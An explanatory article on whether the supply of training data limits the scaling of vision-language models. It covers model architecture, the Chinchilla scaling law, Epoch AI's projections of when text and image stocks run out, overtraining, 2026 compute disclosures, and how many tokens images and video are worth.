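# Is high-quality training data the limit on scaling vision-language models?

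## What it means for data to limit a vision-language model

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, and in some cases images. A user can give it a photograph and ask what it shows, or a scanned invoice and ask for the total. Developers train a neural network on very large amounts of text and captioned images, and then on a much smaller collection of questions about images with good answers. Many researchers think the supply of this data now limits the pace of progress. According to the description of EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project on Europe's public supercomputers, performance depends "most critically" on the quantity and quality of training data, ahead of compute (the arithmetic spent on training) and architecture.

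What counts as a data shortage depends on the kind of data, and the kinds that matter depend on how developers build and train the models.

### The parts of the model

Nearly all current vision-language models have three parts, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts* as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them.

The image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, each of which is a string of numbers. It usually cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a transformer, a type of network that can update each vector using information from all the others. A picture 224 pixels on a side yields 196 squares of that size, and doubling the side yields 784. The resulting vectors are the image's tokens, the units that the model reads. In text, a token is a word or a piece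 of a word.

The language model does most of the processing. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A small network called a projector can connect the image encoder to the language model by reshaping the image vectors so that they can be placed before the user's question as if they were words. Alternatively, extra layers can let the language model use the image vectors as it generates text. A few designs drop the separate encoder and convert each image into codes from a fixed vocabulary, so that one network predicts image codes and words in the same way.

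### What each stage of training uses

Developers usually train the image encoder first, on image–caption pairs, teaching it to match each picture to its own caption and no other. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP, the model that made this method popular, used 400 million captioned images, while recent encoders have used between 2 and 10 billion.

The language model starts with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary web text. In late fusion, developers finish a text-only model, attach the encoder and continue pretraining on images and text together. In early fusion, they mix the two from the start. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compares these recipes using plain text, interleaved documents, which are web pages with their images kept in place, and image–caption pairs. Interleaved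 documents look much like the text the model has already trained on. Captions are mostly alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture, and Liew and colleagues treat them as the main source of visual ability in practice.

A pretrained model continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions about images with good responses. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) built *FineVision*, the largest open collection of such examples when it appeared, by merging more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples with 17 million images and 9.5 billion tokens of answers. They converted much of this data from other formats, turning captions into replies to prompts such as "Describe this image", and labels such as "cat left of dog" into yes-or-no questions. Other samples cover charts, documents, mathematics and the operation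 of computer screens.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to update the whole model. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) freezes the image encoder and updates the language model in its recipe for LLaVA-1.5, but updates everything in its recipe for Qwen2-VL. When the encoder is frozen, fine-tuning data cannot teach the model to recognize anything that the encoder's vectors leave out.

Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs good questions and a reliable way to grade the answers, but no example answers to copy. For images, the grading might rely on the known numbers behind a chart, or on people's judgments of which of two descriptions is better.

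### The scaling law

Developers predict the result of a large training run from a scaling law, a formula that they fit to many smaller runs. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 text models on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited sample of data. Both terms shrink more slowly as N and D grow. With Hoffmann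 and colleagues' value of 0.28 for β, doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term, and the next doubling removes about 18% of what is left.

Size and data both cost compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total C is roughly 6·N·D. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have a bigger model or more tokens, and gives up one to get the other. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which is the point at which one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would help equally. Solving for D gives

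D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that exponent in three ways and got values from 0.50 to 0.54. So the best number of training tokens and the best model size both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and their ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

They then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

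Much of the worry about running out of data goes back to this result. For ten times the compute, the 2022 law recommends about three times as many tokens, while the previous scaling law, from 2020, recommended only 1.8 times as many. Another revision could raise or lower the demand for data again, though the rule has held up so far. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but refitting the law under each reading still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. Data quality may matter more than such details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that cleaner data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

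### When data binds

Substituting D = 20·N into C = 6·N·D gives D = √(20·C/6). *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to project demand for text. By this formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens to train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
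|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.3 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 408 trillion |

(The parameter counts belong to the 20-token column.)

Data limits a model when the compute-optimal number of training tokens exceeds the number of usable tokens. Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP and 30 trillion usable tokens, of which the best plan uses 18 trillion. Another trillion tokens would not lower the loss, but more compute or a better method would. With the same compute but only 10 trillion usable tokens, every new token would help.

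This line is not sharp, partly because developers often overtrain. They give a small model far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the optimal ratio a reasonable guess for the largest models, and the last column of the table shows the resulting demand.

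A data shortage also raises loss gradually. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives the proportional rise in loss at τ tokens per parameter, with compute held constant, as 0.023 times the square of ln √(20/τ). A developer who has half the tokens required by the rule of 20 per parameter, and spends the same compute on a model twice the size, ends up at 5 tokens per parameter and a loss about 1.1% higher. With a quarter of the tokens, the loss is about 4.4% higher. For comparison, doubling the compute of a model like Chinchilla lowers its loss by only about 1%, because most of the loss is the E term, which no training removes. Missing half the data thus hurts nearly as much as missing half the compute, which is a real handicap but far from a hard limit.

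The formula also treats every token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models for less than one epoch, a full pass over the data, so their fit doesn't measure how much a model learns from a second or third pass. If models learn well from repeated data, the usable stock is effectively larger than a count of unique tokens suggests.

Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data outside text. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately to text, images and audio, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in step for images. But the figure of 20 comes from text models in which every token passes through every parameter. It is not constant for images, because their token count depends on the resolution and the encoder. Many large multimodal models are also now mixtures-of-experts,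 in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and this changes the compute formula. The 18 trillion is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The 18 trillion tokens are also a total, and a vision-language model needs several kinds of data that may not replace one another, so demand has to be compared with supply separately for each kind. If a developer wants a tenth of the tokens to come from captioned images, the stock of usable captioned images has to cover 1.8 trillion tokens, however much plain text there is. Not counting the captions, that is about 9 billion images at 196 tokens each, or 2.3 billion at 784.

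### Four different claims

People who say that vision-language models are short of data usually mean one of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Data could limit a vision-language model because too few images exist. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) project that training sets will use up the world's images between 2030 and 2060. In theory, they write, such dates mark the point where data replaces compute as the "taut", or binding, constraint. The claim that images are too few gains support if the number that exist, converted into tokens, is below what the largest planned training runs would want, and it fails if the stock is many times larger. A count doesn't show whether the images are useful, and the team admitted they had little idea how to recognise a high-quality one.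 They had a working definition of high-quality text, as material that has passed some filter of usefulness such as peer review or readers' votes, but for images they could point only to crude measures like resolution.

*Too few good image–text pairs exist.* *Modest-Align* (2025) calls perfectly matched pairs rare, and *DanQing* (2026) describes large Chinese sets of pairs as scarce next to English ones. The claim assumes that some skills cannot be learned from images or text alone. For example, judging whether a sentence comparing two photographs is true requires both the sentence and the photographs. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) test this by holding the numbers of images and texts constant and varying only how many belong together. If loss falls only as the number of true pairs rises, pairs are a separate resource that can run short even when images and text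 are plentiful. Liew and colleagues' law includes an exchange rate that measures how much a token of plain text helps the model predict captions compared with a token of caption data. A rate close to zero would support the claim, while a rate close to one would undermine it. Good results from machine-written captions would also count against it, since any image could then become a pair for the cost of running a captioning model, though *Let ViT Speak* (2026) lists the cost of acquiring high-quality captions among the limits of its own method.

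*Too little expert-quality fine-tuning data exists.* *UniData* (2026) says that scarce training data limits the performance of multimodal models, and Wiedmann and colleagues call the state of public datasets a "critical bottleneck" for open research. They say public datasets are fragmented, inconsistent and contaminated with test questions, while companies train on large private collections. This establishes a shortage only for some developers. The scaling law doesn't help much here either, because *FineVision*'s answers total about one two-thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens above, no 20-token rule exists for fine-tuning, and a lower loss need not mean better answers. Liew and colleagues found reductions in vision loss that did not carry over to vision benchmarks.

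Researchers therefore have to test the claim directly, by holding the model and compute constant, adding fine-tuning examples, and seeing whether scores on questions outside the training set keep rising. If scores leveled off early, the model would not be limited by a shortage of similar examples. *OnceSelect* (2026) gives a reason to expect early leveling, since it reports that popular datasets contain many redundant and even mismatched samples. Data could still be the limit in a narrower sense, if ordinary examples are abundant but hard ones, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, are scarce. To support that version, an experiment would have to show that a modest number of expert examples raises scores where a large number of ordinary ones does not.

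*The data exists, but developers cannot get it legally or cheaply.* *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that in under a year, websites closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and in similar collections. They did this through robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone. Private data is even harder to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that social platforms and messaging apps hold about as much text as the open web, but they expect that training on it would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Gould (2026) notes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that Getty Images has already sued Stability AI, accusing it of training an image generator on millions of Getty pictures without permission, and that Getty then signed a display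 agreement with OpenAI in June 2026.

Rights holders dispute that the law is the obstacle. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, writes for the Copyright Alliance that most of the more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies share one issue, fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Alliance's answer, as the title suggests, is for developers to buy licences. If that is right, access to data depends on price. Evidence that data limits the models would then be that they got worse because licence fees rose until developers left useful data unbought, or because court rulings forced developers to drop it. If developers signed licences and their models kept improving at the same rate, that would be evidence against it.

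An experiment can also show that data matters without supporting any of the four. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changes only the pretraining data, holding architecture, training recipe and compute fixed, and reports large gains. But curation chooses, mixes and rewrites data that developers already have, so a large gain may mean that they had been using good data badly.

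## How dates for running out of data are projected

The best-known dates for a data shortage concern the number of images that exist. Villalobos and colleagues projected them in 2022 by drawing two curves, one for the number of images on the internet and one for the number in the largest training set. The second curve rises faster, and the exhaustion date is the year it reaches the first. They did the same for text, and those dates were earlier and have already arrived, so we can now check how well the method works.

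### Estimating the stock

Most data on the internet comes from ordinary users. The team therefore modelled the stock by multiplying the number of people online each year by the amount each person produces, then adding up all past years. They calculated the number of people online by multiplying United Nations population projections by the share of people with internet access, which follows an S-curve from zero in 1990 to half in 2018. For simplicity, they kept output per person constant. They checked the model by fitting it to the monthly number of posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, and it matched better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. Under this model, the stock of images was growing by about 8% a year in 2022, and its growth slows to 1% a year by 2100.

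The team estimated the stock of images in two ways. The first adds up the images on the big platforms. They counted each second of YouTube video as one image, assumed that 10% to 50% of the video was usable, and got 120 to 620 billion new images in 2022. For photographs, they extrapolated from the 3.2 billion shared each day in 2015 on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook to 5 to 20 billion a day. They divided this by 5 to 15, because people share the same picture several times, which left 170 billion to 1 trillion distinct photographs a year. Video and photographs together come to about 9.5 trillion images over the history of the internet. The second estimate starts from a commercial forecaster's much lower figure of 50 to 200 billion images for 2022 and gives a stock of about 1.3 trillion.

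The combined median is 4.4 trillion images. The paper gives a 90% interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion, which can't be right because the median falls outside it. The lower end is probably a typo for 0.81 trillion, since the midpoint between 0.81 and 23 trillion on a logarithmic scale is 4.3 trillion, close to the median. An unknown share of these images is in private messages on WhatsApp and Snapchat, so it isn't available to anyone who trains models.

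### Projecting demand

The team defined the size of a dataset as the number of unique images, regardless of how often the model sees each one. The largest dataset in 2022 had 3 billion images. The team used two methods to project future dataset sizes.

The simpler method assumes past growth will continue. Image datasets had doubled about every 41.5 months, or grown 22% a year, and the team thought growth of 18% to 31% a year was likely. They were not very confident in this estimate, because the old trend had broken down in the previous four years, when a few models used far more data than any before them.

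The other method starts from compute. Villalobos and colleagues thought past dataset growth might be a misleading guide, because an unusually large rise in compute had supported it. They took a projection of the compute available to the largest training run in each future year and calculated the best dataset size for that much compute, using the rule that this size grows with the square root of compute. The compute projection covers a wide range, including scenarios in which the world spends 1% of its GDP on the largest run. The method is even less reliable for images because the square-root rule comes from text.

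### Where the curves cross

Steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the crossing is easy to work out by hand:

years = log₁₀(stock ÷ largest dataset) / (growth of datasets − growth of stock)

Both growth rates are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If the stock is 1 trillion images, close to the lower of the two estimates, and the largest dataset has 3 billion, the stock is 333 times larger, a gap of 2.52 orders of magnitude. If datasets grow by 0.11 orders a year (29%) and the stock by 0.033 (8%), the gap shrinks by 0.077 orders a year. Dividing 2.52 by 0.077 gives about 33 years, or 2055 counting from 2022. By then the stock and the largest dataset would each hold about 12 trillion images.

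The projected date varies widely across the range of inputs the team considered plausible. The table keeps growth of the data stock at 8% and changes the other two inputs.

| Yearly growth of the largest image dataset | Years to exhaust 1 trillion images | Years to exhaust 4.4 trillion images |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 65 | 81 |
| 22% | 47 | 59 |
| 29% | 33 | 41 |
| 31% | 30 | 38 |

If datasets grow 29% a year, a stock ten times larger would last only 13 years longer. Slowing that growth to 22% would instead add 14 years. The projection also depends on how fast the stock grows. In 2024, the same team found that the number of pages in Google's index had fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, perhaps because old links stop working about as fast as new pages appear. If the stock of images also stopped growing, the 33 years would shrink to 23.

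### The dates for images

Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each input to this calculation instead of a single number, which gave a median date and a 90% interval for each pair of curves. The dates are decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Continuing the past trend in dataset size | Following projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |
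| All text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |

The median of 2046 is nine years earlier than the 2055 worked out by hand above, though 2055 still falls inside the interval. To use up a stock of 4.4 trillion by 2046, the largest dataset would have to grow by about 46% a year, well above the 18% to 31% that the team called likely. Presumably the few very large recent datasets pulled the simulated curve upwards.

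Villalobos and colleagues spent less time on images than on text, and they advised readers to treat their image figures as lower bounds. If the true stock is larger, images will run out later than projected. In 2024 they estimated that people take a couple of trillion photographs a year, at least ten times the forecaster's figure they had used in 2022, although many photographs never leave the phone.

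The Epoch AI team also gave a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the scaling of machine-learning models by 2040. They got this number by polling some Epoch AI staff and taking the geometric mean of the answers (the nth root of the product of n answers), not from the curves. A geometric mean gives more weight to low answers than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 5% and 80% is 20%, while their ordinary average is 42.5%. The estimate covers all kinds of training data, not images specifically.

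Taken at face value, the curves would justify a much higher number, since they show high-quality text running out in 2024 and images, on the compute trend, just before 2040. The team presumably expected developers to find a way around the shortage. They called their own assumption of no major gains in data efficiency unrealistic, and pointed out that developers had little reason to economise on unlabelled data because they had never been short of it. They also listed ways the stock could grow, such as synthetic data or road video recorded by large fleets of self-driving cars.

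Two of their other caveats instead suggest that data could run short sooner, and these matter more for vision-language models. The count includes every image, regardless of quality. If only 1% of a trillion images were useful, the stock would be 10 billion, and by the hand calculation datasets would reach that size in about seven years, around 2029. The count also leaves out labels. Villalobos and colleagues noted in a footnote that labelled data is usually much harder to get and might be the bottleneck even though models need less of it. The image dates therefore don't project when captions or fine-tuning data would run short.

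### What became of the text forecast

One projection was that high-quality text would run out around 2024. It used an estimate of the number of words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they roughly did at the time, with filtered web pages supplying most of the rest. This gave about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or 11 trillion tokens. The weak point was the fixed share of web text, because it meant that the small supply of books and papers also limited how much web text counted as high-quality.

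Demand then reached that limit roughly when projected. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, an openly released language model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, which was more than the entire estimated stock and nearly three times what the 2022 trend in text datasets implies for that spring. Training continued because the usable stock turned out to be far larger than estimated.

In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave two reasons for the change. Penedo and colleagues had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web text could train better models than hand-picked collections, so the estimate no longer had to limit web text in proportion to the supply of books. This made the stock of good text about five times larger. Muennighoff and colleagues, also in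 2023, found that a model could train on the same data for several epochs without much harm, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by another two to five. Together, the two changes raise a 10-trillion-token stock to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the revision.

The new forecast gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when models would fully use the stock. For models with the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, the central date was 2028, when the team expected a training run of 5×10^28 FLOP. The estimated stock was about thirty times larger than before, but this moved the date only from 2024 to 2028. If demand roughly doubles every year, each doubling of the stock adds about one year, so even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date by only a few years.

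The revision didn't give new dates for images. The team left images out because they thought text was more likely to run short, since images and video are easier to produce. They also thought that adding images would not change the text result much. Even if developers could use all the private text on closed platforms and messaging apps, it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half.

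The loss of OpenAI's newest models has been falling faster, whereas it should be falling more slowly if text had begun to run short. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted straight lines to the results for its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. This would be hard to explain if there were a general shortage of text. It has little bearing on images, though, because the held-out data came from OpenAI's own codebase, and the record alone doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of better methods.

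Better use of data is a plausible part of the explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, newer data alone had cut the compute needed to reach the same benchmark scores by a factor of 12, while newer recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26, so the ratio might not hold for large models.

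Better data doesn't directly change a projected exhaustion date. Developers who get better data usually keep their compute budget and train a better model, so they need as many tokens as before. The date would move only if better filtering changed the number of tokens counted as usable. The filtering used by Penedo and colleagues kept more of the web, which would push the date later, while a stricter filter would keep less and bring the date forward.

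### What overtraining does to the date

The central projection that data will run out in 2028 assumes training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models use far more, and the higher this ratio, the earlier the projected date.

The size of the effect follows from the earlier formula for demand, with τ tokens per parameter in place of 20:

D = √(τ·C/6)

At a fixed compute budget, demand for data grows with the square root of the overtraining. A model trained at five times the usual ratio, or 100 tokens per parameter, needs √5 or about 2.2 times as many tokens, and one trained at a hundred times the usual ratio needs ten times as many. If demand doubles every year, fivefold overtraining brings the date forward by a little over one year and hundredfold by a little over three. Villalobos and colleagues got nearly the same result from their full projection, in which the stock runs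 out in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold. Llama 3 70B, at 214 tokens per parameter, was overtrained about elevenfold.

How much a developer should overtrain depends on its customers. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company with a fixed compute budget that it has to divide between training and serving users. Training costs 6·N·D operations, with N the number of parameters, and serving costs about 2·N for each token that the company sells. The number of tokens it can sell is

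I = I₀ · L^(−r) · P^(−h)

where L is the part of the loss that training can reduce, P is the price per token and I₀ is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to a better model, and h how strongly they respond to a lower price. When r is 7 and h is 1.1, the most profitable plan is close to the ordinary 20 tokens per parameter. Raising h to 2 makes about fivefold overtraining the best choice. With r at 10 and h at 2.4, the best degree of overtraining grows with the compute budget and reaches about a hundredfold at 5×10^25 FLOP.

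Nobody has good measurements of r and h, so the model can't be used to predict how much overtraining to expect. Dataset growth suggests that overtraining has been increasing. The datasets of large language models double about every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), a news summary of Stanford's 2025 AI Index. If the number of tokens per parameter stayed constant, compute that doubles every five months would make datasets double only every ten months.

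After the crossing, developers could undertrain, which means spending more compute on ever larger models with the same data. Under the scaling law, limited model size and limited data contribute similar amounts of loss at the compute-optimal point, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the loss that training can reduce. A compute-optimal developer with unlimited data would need roughly a hundred times more compute to halve that loss, since it falls as compute to the power of about −0.15. Undertraining can therefore match the gains from at most two orders of magnitude of normal scaling. In the toy model by Villalobos and colleagues, reaching that limit takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute and sustains slowing progress for three to six years after the crossing.

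### Demand in 2026

The 2024 revision projected that the largest training run would reach 5×10^28 FLOP in 2028. If compute grew about fourfold a year until then, the largest run of 2026 would use about 3×10^27 FLOP. At least one leading developer has been training most of its models with much less compute.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure also counts reinforcement learning, so pretraining took less. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used at most a thirtieth of the compute on the path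 to 5×10^28 FLOP, which lowers the compute-optimal demand for data by a factor of more than five.

The word "most" allows for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from hardware and prices, replied in the same thread that the biggest Claude models might well be above 10^26, and used 3×10^26 as a working figure for one of them, Fable 5.0. Nesov also guessed that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 would take about 1.5×10^27, down from an earlier estimate of 6×10^27. The table converts these figures into tokens, using the formula from the last part. For comparison, the 2024 estimate of the stock of text was 300 trillion tokens.

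| Training run | FLOP | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter | Tokens at 2,000 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 | 3×10^26 | 32 trillion | 71 trillion | 316 trillion |
| Nesov's guess for the January 2027 run | 1.5×10^27 | 71 trillion | 158 trillion | 707 trillion |
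| The 2024 projection for 2028 | 5×10^28 | 408 trillion | 913 trillion | 4,080 trillion |

A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 6% of the stock at the ordinary ratio and 14% with fivefold overtraining. Even hundredfold overtraining, which was projected to exhaust the stock in 2025, would leave more than a third of it unused. The largest runs are closer to the limit. If Nesov's guess for January 2027 is about right, fivefold overtraining would use half of the stock.

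The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, so Nesov's estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models count only the parameters that each token uses. Nesov's original guess was 650 billion of these parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. These are one outsider's inferences, but they show how much an estimate of data demand can change when a developer reveals a single figure about compute.

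Generalising from Anthropic to the rest of the industry is risky. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. Developers usually keep their training compute secret. If McCandlish is right, other companies' runs are larger and use more data.

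Spending is a poor substitute for the missing figures on individual training runs. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI), Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. According to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If single training runs grew at that rate, demand for tokens would grow 1.8-fold a year under the square-root rule. But companies also use compute to serve users and run experiments, and only the size of individual runs determines how much data a model needs.

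For images, the numbers so far are closer to the slower of the two 2022 projections. Starting from 3 billion images in 2022, growth of 0.11 orders of magnitude a year gives about 8 billion in 2026. Assuming the same starting point and a stock of 4.4 trillion images, the compute-based date of 2039 would need growth of about 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, which gives about 23 billion in 2026. GoldiCLIP reported between 2 and 10 billion captioned images for recent image encoders.

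## How much image, video and audio data exists, counted in tokens

The dates in the last section are based on counts of images, which are hard to compare with amounts of text. In 2024, Epoch AI expressed the amount of image, video and audio data in text tokens, as part of an analysis of what might limit training runs by 2030. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens.

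That makes 20 trillion items and 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Audio adds only 50 to 100 trillion tokens, based on 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds at just under 100 tokens per second. The text of the indexed web is about 500 trillion tokens before adjusting for quality and repetition. Those two adjustments give the figure of 300 trillion in the last section.

Epoch AI says in its summary that this data could plausibly triple the supply for training, but by the sum above, adding 440 trillion image and video tokens to 500 trillion text tokens multiplies it by only 1.9, or by about 2 with audio. The supply would triple if images and video each matched the text, as Epoch AI suggests they might, but at 22 tokens apiece, they supply only 220 trillion each.

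The gap is wider when measured in compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal run for D tokens takes 0.3·D² operations, so three times the data supports a run nine times larger, while 1.9 times the data supports a run only 3.5 times larger. The ninefold figure is presumably the basis for Epoch AI's statement that images and video would allow runs ten times larger than text alone.

### Where the counts come from

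The 10 trillion images are photographs that people took, whether or not they put them online. Epoch AI started from a market forecast of roughly 1 trillion photographs a year and assumed ten years at that rate. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, read the same forecast as "a couple trillion" a year, so the starting point is uncertain by a factor of two. The 2022 median of 4.4 trillion covers only images that were online.

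The video estimate is better supported. Epoch AI multiplied 14 billion YouTube videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, then rounded up to 10 trillion to cover the rest of the internet. It argued that the total is unlikely to be much larger because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic.

Villalobos and colleagues used the same 7% and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated that about 1 trillion seconds of video are uploaded to YouTube each year and assumed ten years of uploads at that rate. They then divided by 7%, assuming that YouTube's share of all video equals its share of traffic. This multiplied the stock by 14 and gave 1,350 trillion tokens of video, three times Epoch AI's later total for images and video together. Their published figure is consistent with a rate of 10 tokens per second, although they state a rate of 30, which would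 have given about 4,000 trillion.

Neither use of the 7% is convincing. A small share of traffic doesn't show that other sites hold little video, and a site's traffic depends on how often people watch its videos as well as how many it has. But the choice between them greatly changes the estimate. Dividing Epoch AI's own 8.6 trillion seconds by 7% and counting 22 tokens per second would give 2,700 trillion tokens, over five times the text of the indexed web. The 10 trillion seconds are better treated as a minimum, since YouTube alone accounts for nearly all of them.

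For audio, Epoch AI added up 143 million podcast episodes of about 40 minutes each, or 350 billion seconds, and 100 million songs on Spotify, or 24 billion seconds. It left out most video soundtracks because they largely repeat what is in the video. Software can compress sound to 1.5 kilobits per second, and a text token can hold 16 bits, which gives a rate of just under 100 tokens per second.

A transcript has far fewer tokens than the audio itself. People speak about three tokens a second, so a trillion seconds of speech would yield about 3 trillion tokens of text. Transcribing podcasts would therefore add little to the supply of text. Epoch AI estimates in a footnote that one year's 30 million podcasts contain 2.7 billion tokens, but its inputs (ten minutes per podcast and three tokens per second) multiply to 54 billion. Even the higher figure is about 0.01% of the indexed web.

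### What one image is worth

The 22 tokens come from a single efficient encoder, which compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 32 codes from a dictionary of 2,048 entries. Each code takes 11 bits, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of roughly 65,000 takes 16, so Epoch AI counted the 32 codes as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

Other estimates of how many text tokens an image is worth vary widely. A 2020 paper by Henighan and colleagues estimated that a 32-by-32-pixel image adds as much information to its description as two or three words would. Another encoder uses 256 codes per image from a much larger dictionary, equivalent to about 290 text tokens. In mid-2024, OpenAI charged customers 255 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image. Chameleon-34B, a model from Meta, turns an image of that size into 1,024 codes. Epoch AI settled on a range of 2 to 290 tokens per image and called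 it "an extremely rough guess". It left out Chameleon's figure because it expects encoders to become more efficient.

The table applies four of these rates to the same 20 trillion items and adds the 500 trillion tokens of text. The text alone would support a training run of 7.5×10^28 FLOP.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Images and video | Total with text | Largest compute-optimal run (FLOP) |
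|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 40 trillion | 540 trillion | 9×10^28 |
| 22 (its central guess) | 440 trillion | 940 trillion | 3×10^29 |
| 290 (top of its range) | 5,800 trillion | 6,300 trillion | 1.2×10^31 |
| 1,024 (Chameleon) | 20,500 trillion | 21,000 trillion | 1.3×10^32 |

At Chameleon's rate of tokens per image, the images alone come to 10 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), twenty times the text of the indexed web. Every row of the table counts the same images, but the choice of rate changes the size of the largest possible training run by a factor of about 1,500.

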